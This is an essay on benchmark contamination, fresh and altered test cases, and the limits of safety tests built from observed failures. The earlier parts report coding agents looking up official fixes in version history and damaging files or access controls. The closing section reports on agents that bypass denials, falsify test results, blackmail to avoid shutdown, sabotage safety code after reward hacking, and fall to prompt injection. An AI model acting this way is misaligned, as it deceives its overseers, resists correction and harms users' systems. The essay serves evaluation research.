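*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of the GSM8K set of school word problems. People wrote all 1,205 GSM1k problems without help from language models.

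The team tried to match the difficulty of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Because models have more trouble with large numbers, the team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as in GSM8K. The team kept 57% of the 2,108 problems written.

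Three checks suggested that the new problems matched the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also scored about the same on both sets.

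The checks give stronger evidence that the new problems match the old ones in style than in difficulty. With only fourteen people, the difference in solving speed has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, so the new problems could have been about 10% slower to solve. Language models that old solve very few such problems, so their scores could hardly have shown a difference in difficulty.

The main results are better evidence that GSM1k and GSM8K match in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, but others with similar GSM8K scores hardly dropped. If the GSM1k problems were harder, all these models should have scored lower. By the formula that fitted the CIFAR-10 results, a shift in difficulty that takes one model from 80% to 72% would take another from 95% to about 92%. But the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop, and some Claude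 models did slightly better on the new problems.

For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain a drop of 8 points, but it could easily explain a drop of 2 points in a single model. The pattern within model families is more convincing, because almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, regardless of size. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

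Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They concluded that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

To look for memorisation, they measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was 0.36, which accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks. (The paper also calls 0.36 a squared correlation, but its other statistics fit 0.36 as the correlation itself.)

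Some exceptions suggest other causes. The Llemma models assigned the test a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped, and their training data contained only a few GSM8K problems. The Math-Shepherd model's score dropped a lot even though it assigned the test a low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of a solution, which may have taught it GSM8K's methods without exposing it to the text. A drop can also occur without a leak if developers choose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

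### Questions from new papers

Many websites publish suitable test material with a date attached. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming competitions and records when each appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. LiveBench regularly replaces some of its questions in mathematics, reasoning and other subjects.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, introduce ArxivRollBench, a test that a program generates anew every six months. The program takes short passages from recent papers in eight fields on the preprint site arXiv and turns them into three types of multiple-choice question. A model has to put shuffled parts of a passage in order, fill gaps with the missing sentences, or pick the sentence that comes next. The team uses each edition for one round of evaluation and then publishes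 it, marked as expired.

Although the questions are new, some of the tested models may have been trained on the papers they draw on. The first edition used papers from April to September 2024, and the team tested it on models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3. A model that has memorized a passage can also reproduce the order of its sentences.

The compact version of the 2026 edition has 1,121 questions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 ranked first with 70.8%. However, the ranking leaves out empty responses, and Kimi answered only 7.9% of the questions, so it got 5.6% of the whole test right. Among the models that answered nearly everything, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.2%, GPT-5.5 54.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 53.4%. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the test did not separate these three models, even though all three scored far below 100%.

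Two other Gemini models scored zero, though none of their responses were empty. Guessing would have given them about 25%, so the likely cause is a fault in how the team ran or marked the test.

The gap-filling questions, about 30% of the test, do little to separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-5.5 answered about 29% of them correctly, while a version of Llama 3.2 with only 3 billion parameters answered about 30% correctly on a larger sample. Both scores are close to what guessing would produce. The missing sentences may fit equally well in several orders, or the marking may be faulty.

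Liang and colleagues also use the new questions to estimate how much public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. Their measure is 2(a − b)/(a + b), where a is the public score and b is the fresh score in the same field. A model with 70% on a public economics test and 30% on questions from economics papers would get 0.8. But answering economics questions and reordering sentences are different tasks, so a model could get 0.8 without ever having seen the public test. The GSM1k comparison is more informative because both sets contain the same kind of problem at nearly the same difficulty.

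### New tasks for coding agents

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a programming test it had written from scratch. It has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve's writers invented features that the projects did not have, whereas SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that programmers had already made. One DeepSWE task, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to let users of the ABS programming language select every second or third item of a list. According to Epoch AI, the agents work without internet access, and nobody has added the solutions to the original projects.

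VentureBeat reported that the same models' scores spanned 70 points on DeepSWE but only 30 on SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 with 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 32%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved none of the DeepSWE tasks.

Freshness is only one possible reason for the wider range, because DeepSWE's tasks are also larger. Their reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, though their instructions are less than half as long. A weak agent that can manage a small repair may fail every large one, even if it has never seen either test.

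Marking errors are another. Datacurve had a language model judge solutions to 30 tasks from each benchmark. By its judgement, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while the rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. If a model truly solves a share p of the tasks, SWE-bench Pro's error rates would give it an expected score of

0.76p + 0.085(1 − p) = 0.085 + 0.675p.

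A true range of 70 points would therefore shrink to about 47. This shrinkage would explain a large part of the difference between the two benchmarks without any effect from memory. The estimate depends on the judge being right, though OpenAI also found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro's tasks.

New tasks prevent one obvious problem, which is that a system can look up the published solution. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the official repair in the project's version history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. DeepSWE's tasks are new, so there was no official repair to find. When Datacurve checked again in early June 2026, none of the projects had since added a similar feature.

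With only 113 tasks, the test can detect large differences between systems but not small ones. A score near 50% has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the 2-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5's 14-point lead over GPT-5.4 is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. The public leaderboard's margins of error are often smaller, but they cover only variation between repeated runs, not the choice of tasks.

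DeepSWE has faults of its own. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions through the benchmark's own tests, and four failed. Each failed again when run alone, but Kim could not tell whether the cause was the task, an unreliable test or a changed software package. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so Datacurve could have run it before release.

VentureBeat lists further limits. All agents had to edit files through a general command line instead of the editing tools their developers had trained them to use. The projects are all popular and open-source, none of the tasks uses Java or C++, and few involve tracking down a bug. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the benchmark's success, although it published the tasks and the agents' full records for others to check.

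### Comparing scores across editions

When an evaluator replaces old cases with new ones, a change in score may come from the model or from the cases. Suppose model A scored 70% on last year's edition, and a newer model B scores 72% on this year's. B seems slightly better. To compare them on the same cases, the evaluator reruns A on the new edition.

| | Last year's edition | This year's edition |
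|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 62% |
| Model B | not tested | 72% |

A has not changed, so the new edition is 8 points harder for it, and B's real lead is about 10 points. (A must be an unchanged copy that has not seen the old cases, or part of its drop could be an adaptivity gap.)

The 8-point correction doesn't apply equally to every model, because a model near 100% has few borderline cases to lose. Statisticians often use the Rasch model instead, in which the probability of passing a case is

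p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z)),

where θ is the system's ability and z is the case's difficulty. If all the cases in an edition are equally hard, A's two scores imply that z rose by 0.36. Removing this increase gives B an expected score of about 79% on last year's edition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page shows a fit of this kind to 36,289 responses from 68 systems. When the lab compared a solved attempt with a failed one, neither of which it had used for the fit, the model gave the solved attempt the higher probability about 84% of the time.

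If model A is no longer available, the evaluator can still compare it with model B on hidden cases included in both editions. Suppose that of 100 such anchor cases, A passed 70 last year and B passes 80 this year. This again suggests a 10-point lead, but if the models succeed and fail independently, they disagree on about 38 cases and the lead is only 10/√38, or about 1.6 standard errors. Anchor cases also stay in use longer than the rest, so they have more time to leak. If B passes 5 of its 80 only because they leaked, its real lead is 5 points instead of 10.

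Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) kept the same tasks as the earlier version but repaired some of the tests and marked the agents' work in a clean environment. To compare the versions, Datacurve ran ten configurations of five models on both.

| Configuration | First version | Version 1.1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 70% | 67% | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 48% | 54% | +6.0 |
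| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 58% | 59% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 56% | 52% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium effort | 28% | 37% | +9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 32% | 30% | −1.8 |

Across all ten models, the average change was +0.9 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so the new version was neither clearly harder nor clearly easier. But someone who had rerun only Gemini 3.5 Flash would have concluded the new version was 9 points easier. A single anchor model is not enough to tell whether difficulty has changed, especially if it differs from the models being compared.

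Comparing scores across versions can also hide a difference between systems. Claude Fable 5 scored 70% on version 1.1, the same as GPT-5.5 on the first version. When both were tested on version 1.1, Fable 5 led by 3 points, although with 113 tasks that lead is too small to be sure of.

Anchors also need to be neither too weak nor too strong. Ten small open models took both the 2025 and 2026 editions of ArxivRollBench, and none of their scores changed by more than a point. Most scored between 21% and 30%, which is close to guessing, so they would probably have scored about the same even if the questions had become much harder. Of two stronger DeepSeek models, one scored 2.9 points lower on the 2026 edition and the other scored 5.5 points higher.

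The scoring rule must also stay the same. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 seemed to improve from 7.2% to 38.5% between these editions, but the 2026 figure leaves out the four in five questions for which the model returned nothing. Its 2026 score over all the questions was 7.4%.

### Generating cases automatically

People can write a limited number of cases, but a program can produce a new one for every query. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who turned benchmark problems into small programs. Each time someone tests a model, the program fills in new numbers, calculates the answer, and never uses that version again. Using this method, Srivastava and colleagues found signs of substantial contamination on the MATH benchmark, including in the leading models of the time.

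Because no query reuses a case, a leaked answer doesn't help a model, and a high score can't come from luck on a familiar set. But the problems differ only in their numbers. If a problem about two trains is in the training data, a model may learn its steps and pass every version of it without being able to solve a new kind of problem.

This also limits how much the extra cases add. Suppose a program makes 200 versions of each of 50 problems, or 10,000 cases, and the results on versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for grouped cases, the standard error of an 80% score is 5.1 points, about the same as with 62 independent cases. Writing another 50 problems would reduce the error far more than generating another million versions of the old ones.

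Any error in the generator also affects every case it makes. To check their generator, Liang and colleagues used it to write the computer-science questions 32 times from the same papers, then tested one model on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of less than 1 point, which shows that the generator's random choices matter little. The questions could still be unsound, because a rule that produces ambiguous questions will produce them in all 32 sets.

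When a language model writes the cases, its mistakes can end up in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 5% of the cases, a perfect system would score 95%. A model closely related to the one that wrote the key, making exactly the same mistakes, would score 100% and rank above the perfect system, although its true score is 95%. To reduce this risk, evaluators can calculate the answers with ordinary software, or have people solve the cases independently, as the GSM1k team did.

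### How long freshness lasts

Once a case is public, it is no longer fresh for later models. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* download contains the tasks, the hidden tests and the reference solutions, which developers may now pick up by accident when they collect training data from the web. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's own tests in November 2026. That score is weaker evidence of unaided ability than GPT-5.5's 70% in May, because GPT-5.5 was finished before the tasks came out.

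The GSM1k team kept its problems private at first, but it had to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. It therefore held back a few extra problems that no model had seen, in case the rest leaked. The team promised to publish everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%, because it expected that such problems would no longer distinguish between models by then.

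New cases of the same difficulty would not have prevented this. Suppose two systems really solve 97% and 98% of school word problems. If their failures are independent, it takes about 3,800 fresh cases to detect that difference four times out of five, more than three times as many as GSM1k has.

In the comparison by Akhtar and colleagues, LiveBench did not clearly separate the leading systems, even though it is regularly renewed. LiveCodeBench did better. The top scores on DeepSWE can still rise, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists it as not saturated. But its tasks are much larger than those of SWE-bench Pro as well as newer, so freshness may not be the only reason.

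## What do altered and adversarial cases show?

Good new cases are slow to write, so evaluators also reuse old ones with changes. A changed case allows a closer comparison than a fresh one, because the evaluator can check whether a system that passed the original case still passes when one thing in it is changed.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a test includes the task of writing a program that saves every customer's invoice in a file named after the customer. The existing check runs the program for a customer called Smith and looks for a file called "Smith". An evaluator can do four things with this case:

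1. Change a surface detail that should not matter. The program now has to save receipts instead of invoices. Any system that can do the original task should manage this one.
2. Change a requirement, so that the correct answer changes. Filenames must now be in lower case, so the file should be called "smith". A system that reproduces a remembered solution will fail.
3. Strengthen the marking. The task stays the same, but the check now includes two customers called Smith. A program that overwrites the first invoice with the second used to pass and now fails.
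4. Search for cases that a given system fails. A tester tries accents, very long names and punctuation until the system's program breaks on "A/B Ltd", then adds that case to the test.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each problem, so every model took 50 tests of 100 problems each. The models' scores varied from test to test and fell when the numbers changed.

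*GSM-Symbolic* also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, a problem about counting pencils might mention that six of them are blue. A single clause of this kind lowered scores by up to 65%. The paper suggested that the language models of the time could not reason logically and were repeating steps from their training data.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) used the paper to show how basic statistics can change how such results are read. Luck could explain much of the variation in scores between versions. A model with a true score of 80% has a standard error of up to 4 points on 100 problems, so its scores on 50 such tests could range from about 71% to 89%.

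The altered problems also contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. The GSM1k team had removed problems from its own set to avoid this. When researchers later reanalysed 20 open models, only half showed a statistically significant change in score, and the larger numbers accounted for about half of those changes.

The largest drops from irrelevant clauses are too big to be luck, but they are weak evidence of memorisation. Details in a school problem usually matter, so a model trained on many such problems may have learnt to use every number it finds. This habit would affect it just as much on problems it had never seen, and it is a weakness if users' documents are full of irrelevant details. The results also come from 2024 models rather than current ones.

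### Changing the correct answer

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026) built MaxxBench from 89 of the DeepSWE programming tasks. They changed either the requirements or the agent's starting code, for example by requiring lower-case filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, these small changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

That paper repeated the comparison with two models, running each original task four times and each changed task twice. The last column of the table gives the scores we would expect if the changes only made the tasks harder, by the same amount for both models. These scores come from the formula that fitted the CIFAR-10 results, with a shift of 0.45.

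| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop (points) | Predicted from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 60% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 70% |

Both drops are unlikely to be due to luck. Even if results on the two versions of a task were unrelated and each model had run every task only once, the standard errors would be 6.9 and 6.3 points, so the drops are at least 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors.

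The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to familiar tasks. But the predicted scores are within 3 points of the measured ones, so a uniform increase in difficulty would explain the results equally well. Lower-case filenames may go against a project's usual style, and an agent that has never seen the original task could also overlook the instruction to use them.

The wrong answers can be more informative than the score. A system that fails the changed invoice task by producing a file called "Smith" has given the correct answer to the original task, and may have memorized it. If it produces no file, memory is a less likely cause. Evaluators should count how many failures match the old answer and compare that with the number for a model that never saw the original, since a careless model might also write "Smith". Kimi K3.1 Pro gave this kind of evidence on the edited Terminal-Bench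 tasks when it kept following hidden rules that the new instructions contradicted.

In October 2026, a single changed question led an online commentator to accuse MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, of keeping questions from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis had sent the questions to MiniMax's servers to test an earlier model. About 600 of the 6,000 questions are public and the rest are secret.

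TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* (2026) describes how the commentator slightly changed a public question so that it had a different correct answer. The other models passed, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave the old answer. This is weak evidence that the model had memorised the original question, because it comes from only one question. It is no evidence that MiniMax kept the secret questions, because the model could have learnt a public one from the web.

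### Separating memory from difficulty

Altering a task can make it harder for every model, whether or not the model has seen the original. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the detailed descriptions in programming tasks with the shorter requests that real users tend to write. All seven models solved fewer tasks, and each lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, roughly as we would expect when every model has less information. The two models in the MaxxBench replication also lost similar fractions of their scores, 18% and 19%.

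To find out how much of a drop in score comes from memory, an evaluator needs a control that measures how much harder the changed version is. One option is to give both versions to people who have seen neither. If they also do worse on the changed version, it is probably harder. But people and models have trouble with different things. An irrelevant clause may distract a model but not a person, so an unchanged human score would not prove that the two versions are equally hard for a model that has seen neither.

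A model that never saw the original tasks is a closer control. GPT-5.5 could serve as one for MaxxBench because OpenAI finished it before Datacurve published the DeepSWE tasks. The replication reports no such control.

Suppose a model that may have seen the original tasks scores 84% on them and 68% on the altered versions, while an equally strong model that cannot have seen the originals scores 84% and 72%. The added difficulty of the altered versions then accounts for 12 points of the first model's 16-point drop, and familiarity with the originals for about 4. But with 89 tasks, the standard error of that 4-point estimate could be as large as 9 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point effect could require up to about 3,500 tasks.

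If the control model is much weaker, evaluators also have to adjust its drop for its lower score. This becomes a problem as a benchmark ages, because the only models that certainly were not trained on it are old ones.

The most reliable control has to be prepared before any cases are published. The evaluator writes two versions of every case, decides at random which one to publish, and keeps the other secret. Because the choice is random, the published and secret versions are equally hard on average. If a later model does better on the published versions by more than chance would explain, exposure is the likely cause. This doubles the number of cases to write, but it does not require a second model of equal strength or any assumption about how difficulty affects scores.

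Sometimes an evaluator can score the same attempt in two ways. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Meng, 2026) describes a method for making small changes to harmless coding tasks so that an agent is likely to do damage along the way, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. One set of tests checks whether the agent completed the task, and another checks for the damage. On average, leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without doing the damage. The changed tasks cannot have been too hard to complete, so that does not explain the 37%, though completing them safely may still require more care than the original tasks did.

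### Stricter marking of the same tasks

When an evaluator changes only the marking, the task cannot have become harder. The risk is instead that the new tests reject correct solutions. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and took several steps to limit this risk:

1. A language model, GPT-5, reads the description of the bug, the reference repair and the existing tests, and writes more tests.
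2. It loosens any test that depends on how the reference repair happens to work, and adds tests for relevant lines of code that no test has run yet.
3. It writes wrong repairs that look plausible and pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each repair is relevant to the bug and whether it behaves differently from the reference.
4. If a wrong repair passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a correct alternative fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

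One task involves giving a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 repairs passed without the step that converts other passwords, such as numbers, to text. All 25 fail the new test, which uses a password that is not text.

The researchers collected 11,041 repairs that the top thirty agents had written and that had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. At least one of these repairs failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. The thirty agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The table shows the five agents that originally ranked highest.

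| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Rank among thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 → 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 → 6 |

Despite the precautions, a manual inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 whose new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests, and the figures above include the corrections. About 500 of the 2,184 rejections still come from these 53 tasks. Leaving out the new tests for all 53 reduces the average drop to a more cautious 11.2 points, which is still large.

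Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected repairs. Nearly half had faulty logic, and about a third fixed the main case but missed others. Both are real faults that users could run into.

All thirty agents changed rank, which is weaker evidence than it seems because Liu and colleagues had found that a paired test could not separate any two neighbours among the top thirty entries. Almost any change to the marking will therefore reorder them. UTBoost, an earlier project, rejected fewer than 1% of the passing repairs, yet 24 of the thirty agents changed rank. With the stronger tests, Live-SWE-agent leads TRAE by 16 tasks. By the paired formula, that lead is statistically significant only if their results differ on 66 tasks or fewer.

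The result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found many of the same benchmark's tests too strict, because a test may require a particular function name and still fail to check what the function does with unusual input.

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected repairs that had passed on 97 of 150 sampled SWE-bench Pro tasks, or 65%, compared with 50% on SWE-bench Verified. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and a stronger test has nothing to reject on a task that no agent passed.

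Publishing both scores would help readers judge such corrections. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with its audit results, a list of requirements that are tested but not stated in the tasks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published the findings of its audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores. Yu and colleagues released their strengthened tests, so others can check each rejection.

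### Cases that one model fails

Searching for failures is a good way to find faults, but the resulting cases distort comparisons between models. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases. Models A and B each fail 200, and 100 of those failures are on the same cases. Model C fails 300, and its failures are unrelated to theirs. The table shows how the three models would score on different selections from these cases.

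| Model | All 1,000 cases | The 200 that A fails | The 300 that A or B fails | The 510 that A, B or C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 33% | 61% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 33% | 61% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 41% |

C is the weakest of the three models, but it scores highest on the cases that A fails. A scores zero because the set contains only its failures, and B loses points because it shares some of A's weaknesses. A model more closely related to A, such as another version of it, would score lower than B. The score therefore depends partly on how closely a model resembles the one the testers attacked.

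Collecting the cases that A or B fails makes the comparison between them fair, but C still has an undeserved lead because the cases that only C fails are left out. Once the testers add all of C's failures too, the order is correct. The only cases still missing are those that all three models pass, and these don't affect a paired comparison.

This works only if the testers put every failure they find into the same pool of cases. If they collect an equal number from each model, they hide part of the difference between a model that fails often and one that rarely fails. A model released later has the same advantage that C had, since nobody searched for its failures.

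The tasks in VeriHarm-Bench were meant to provoke damage, so the results do not imply that agents do damage in most ordinary coding tasks. Scoring on a separate random sample avoids this problem. As with debug and operational testing, testers can search for failures to find out what needs fixing, and use the random sample to compare models and estimate their true scores.

Selecting only the cases a model fails also raises the share of faulty cases. If 20 of 1,000 cases have a wrong answer key, a strong model will appear to fail all 20. If it really fails 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 failures. Faulty cases then make up 20 of the 69 selected cases, or 29%, compared with 2% of the original set. Someone therefore needs to check every selected case by hand.

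The best-known attempt to build tests in this way was Dynabench, a web platform described in *Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP* (Kiela et al., 2021). People wrote examples that a chosen model would get wrong but another person would get right. It began with four language tasks, including question answering and recognising hate speech. A better model could become the target of the next round, so the test was meant to get harder as models improved.

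Later work found the distortions we would expect from the example above. Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to filter out easy cases. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. The filter also kept too many cases whose correct answer people disagreed about. In smaller experiments on tests that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's score fell the most.

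SWE-ABS partly avoids this bias because its wrong repairs start from the reference repair, not from any ranked agent's work. But GPT-5 wrote the wrong repairs, so they may resemble the mistakes GPT-5 tends to make, and the new tests may catch those mistakes best. Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 50 tasks with another model, GLM-4.7. Each version strengthened 31 tasks, with average drops of 19.4 points when GPT-5 wrote the repairs and 15.9 when GLM-4.7 did. These results do not show whether either version's tests are harder on agents that use a model related to the one that wrote the repairs.

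### After the altered cases are public

Once altered cases are public, models can be trained on them, as on any other fixed set of cases. A model that has seen both versions of the invoice task can memorize that one answer is "Smith" and the other "smith". The GSM-Symbolic researchers published their problems on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Yu and colleagues suggest using strengthened tests to train programming agents.

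A method of altering cases stays useful longer than any one set of cases, because an evaluator can use it to make new ones. But if every round adds an irrelevant clause to a word problem, developers can train a model to ignore such clauses, and the model may do no better on problems that are difficult in other ways. The evaluator therefore has to vary the kind of change as well as the details.

Strengthening tests is now cheap enough to repeat. SWE-ABS cost about $5 for each task it strengthened, compared with $80 for UTBoost, so all 251 tasks cost roughly $1,250. After every round, though, someone would have to repeat the manual inspection that found the 53 tasks with over-strict tests.

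## What happens when safety tests are built from misbehaviour already seen?

Developers usually write a safety test after somebody has found a failure. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when the company identifies a type of misbehaviour in a model, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and reruns them on later models. For GPT-6.2, these sets covered agents that bypass an explicit denial, mislead users about why a task failed, take destructive actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

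A safety test built from misbehaviour already seen is a regression suite, so a clean result mainly shows that known faults have not returned. Developers also train their models to avoid this misbehaviour, so the same incidents shape both the test and the training. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's description of the limit: a model that is "safer than its predecessor" is one that scored better on tests someone built.

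Cases outside an ordinary benchmark are mostly like those inside it. In safety work, the failures that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of, and they may also be rare. If a model passes n independent cases in a row, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. After passing 1,000 cases, the model could still fail 0.3% of the time, which is 30,000 failures a day in a service that handles ten million tasks a day. Even this limit assumes that the cases are a random sample of what users will ask and that nobody trained the model to pass them.

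A safety test is also saturated when the best models never fail it. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of successful cheating on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 fell to 0%. But in coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that went against instructions fell by almost 80%, leaving about a fifth.

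A model that shows no failures on one test may still fail on another test of the same weakness. The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7% succeeded against its predecessor, Argon. Gray Swan's newer Frontier Hazard Tracker also measures resistance to malicious instructions. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that 2.5% of these succeeded against Carbon and 2.3% against Argon. Both pairs of figures can be right, because the attacks and settings probably differ. But anyone who saw only the first pair would conclude that Carbon no longer had the weakness.

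### A bad tendency can disappear or become confined

Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a test that its program fails and then reports success. The developers collect 200 such incidents and train the model until it behaves well in all of them. The model may have stopped falsifying results altogether, or it may have stopped only in coding tasks with a failing test and still invent figures when it fills in a spreadsheet. Either outcome can happen without the model planning it, because training tends to change behaviour most in situations that resemble the examples.

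Both models pass the 200 cases. The table lists observations that could separate them.

| Observation | If the tendency is gone | If it is confined to some situations |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings of the known incidents | No failures | No failures |
| Kinds of scenario that the training did not cover | Few or no failures | Failures return |
| Harmless questions with details that recall the original bad examples | No failures | Failures become more frequent |
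| A method of detecting failures that played no part in training | Agrees with the old method | Finds failures that the old method misses |
| The same task with and without signs that it is a test | Same behaviour in both | More failures when the signs are missing |

If a model fails in a new scenario, evaluators should check how often a control model without the bad training also fails there, since the scenario may provoke almost any model. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this type for lacking such controls. In a well-known Anthropic test, models threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid a shutdown, but the researchers had removed harmless options one by one until a model made the threat. The result shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do it in ordinary use.

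### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, describes a model whose bad behaviour had become confined to certain situations. The researchers took a model that had finished its main training and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses in production, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. As expected, the model learnt to cheat.

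It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work as an agent on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

The researchers next applied ordinary safety training, in which the model learns from people's preferences between answers to chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it uses tools and takes actions. It would therefore have passed a safety suite made up of chat questions. More varied safety training worked, which fits the idea that the first round had covered too few situations. Because the researchers had given the model its knowledge of cheating, the study doesn't show how often this happens in released models.

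In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced the same pattern on a smaller scale and varied its causes. They built on an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such bad examples, applied repairs that other researchers had proposed, and asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. They then repeated the questions with a detail that recalled the training data, which for the insecure code was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text.

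| Training | Harmful answers, standard questions | Harmful answers, with a reminder of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-related questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4.1) | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |
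| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% |

GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code, as long as the rest were harmless chats. The teaching experiment included the control that the Institute asked for, in which GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code got the same reminder. These models gave almost no harmful answers, so the reminder alone did not cause the other models' harmful answers.

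The last row is weaker evidence because 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400 across three training runs, and they came from just two of the eight questions. With the same reminder, the models trained on 90% insecure code gave harmful answers 25% of the time, so later training on harmless chats seems to have removed most of the tendency in the coding context as well. This result is more hopeful than the other rows, although the standard questions would not have distinguished it from them.

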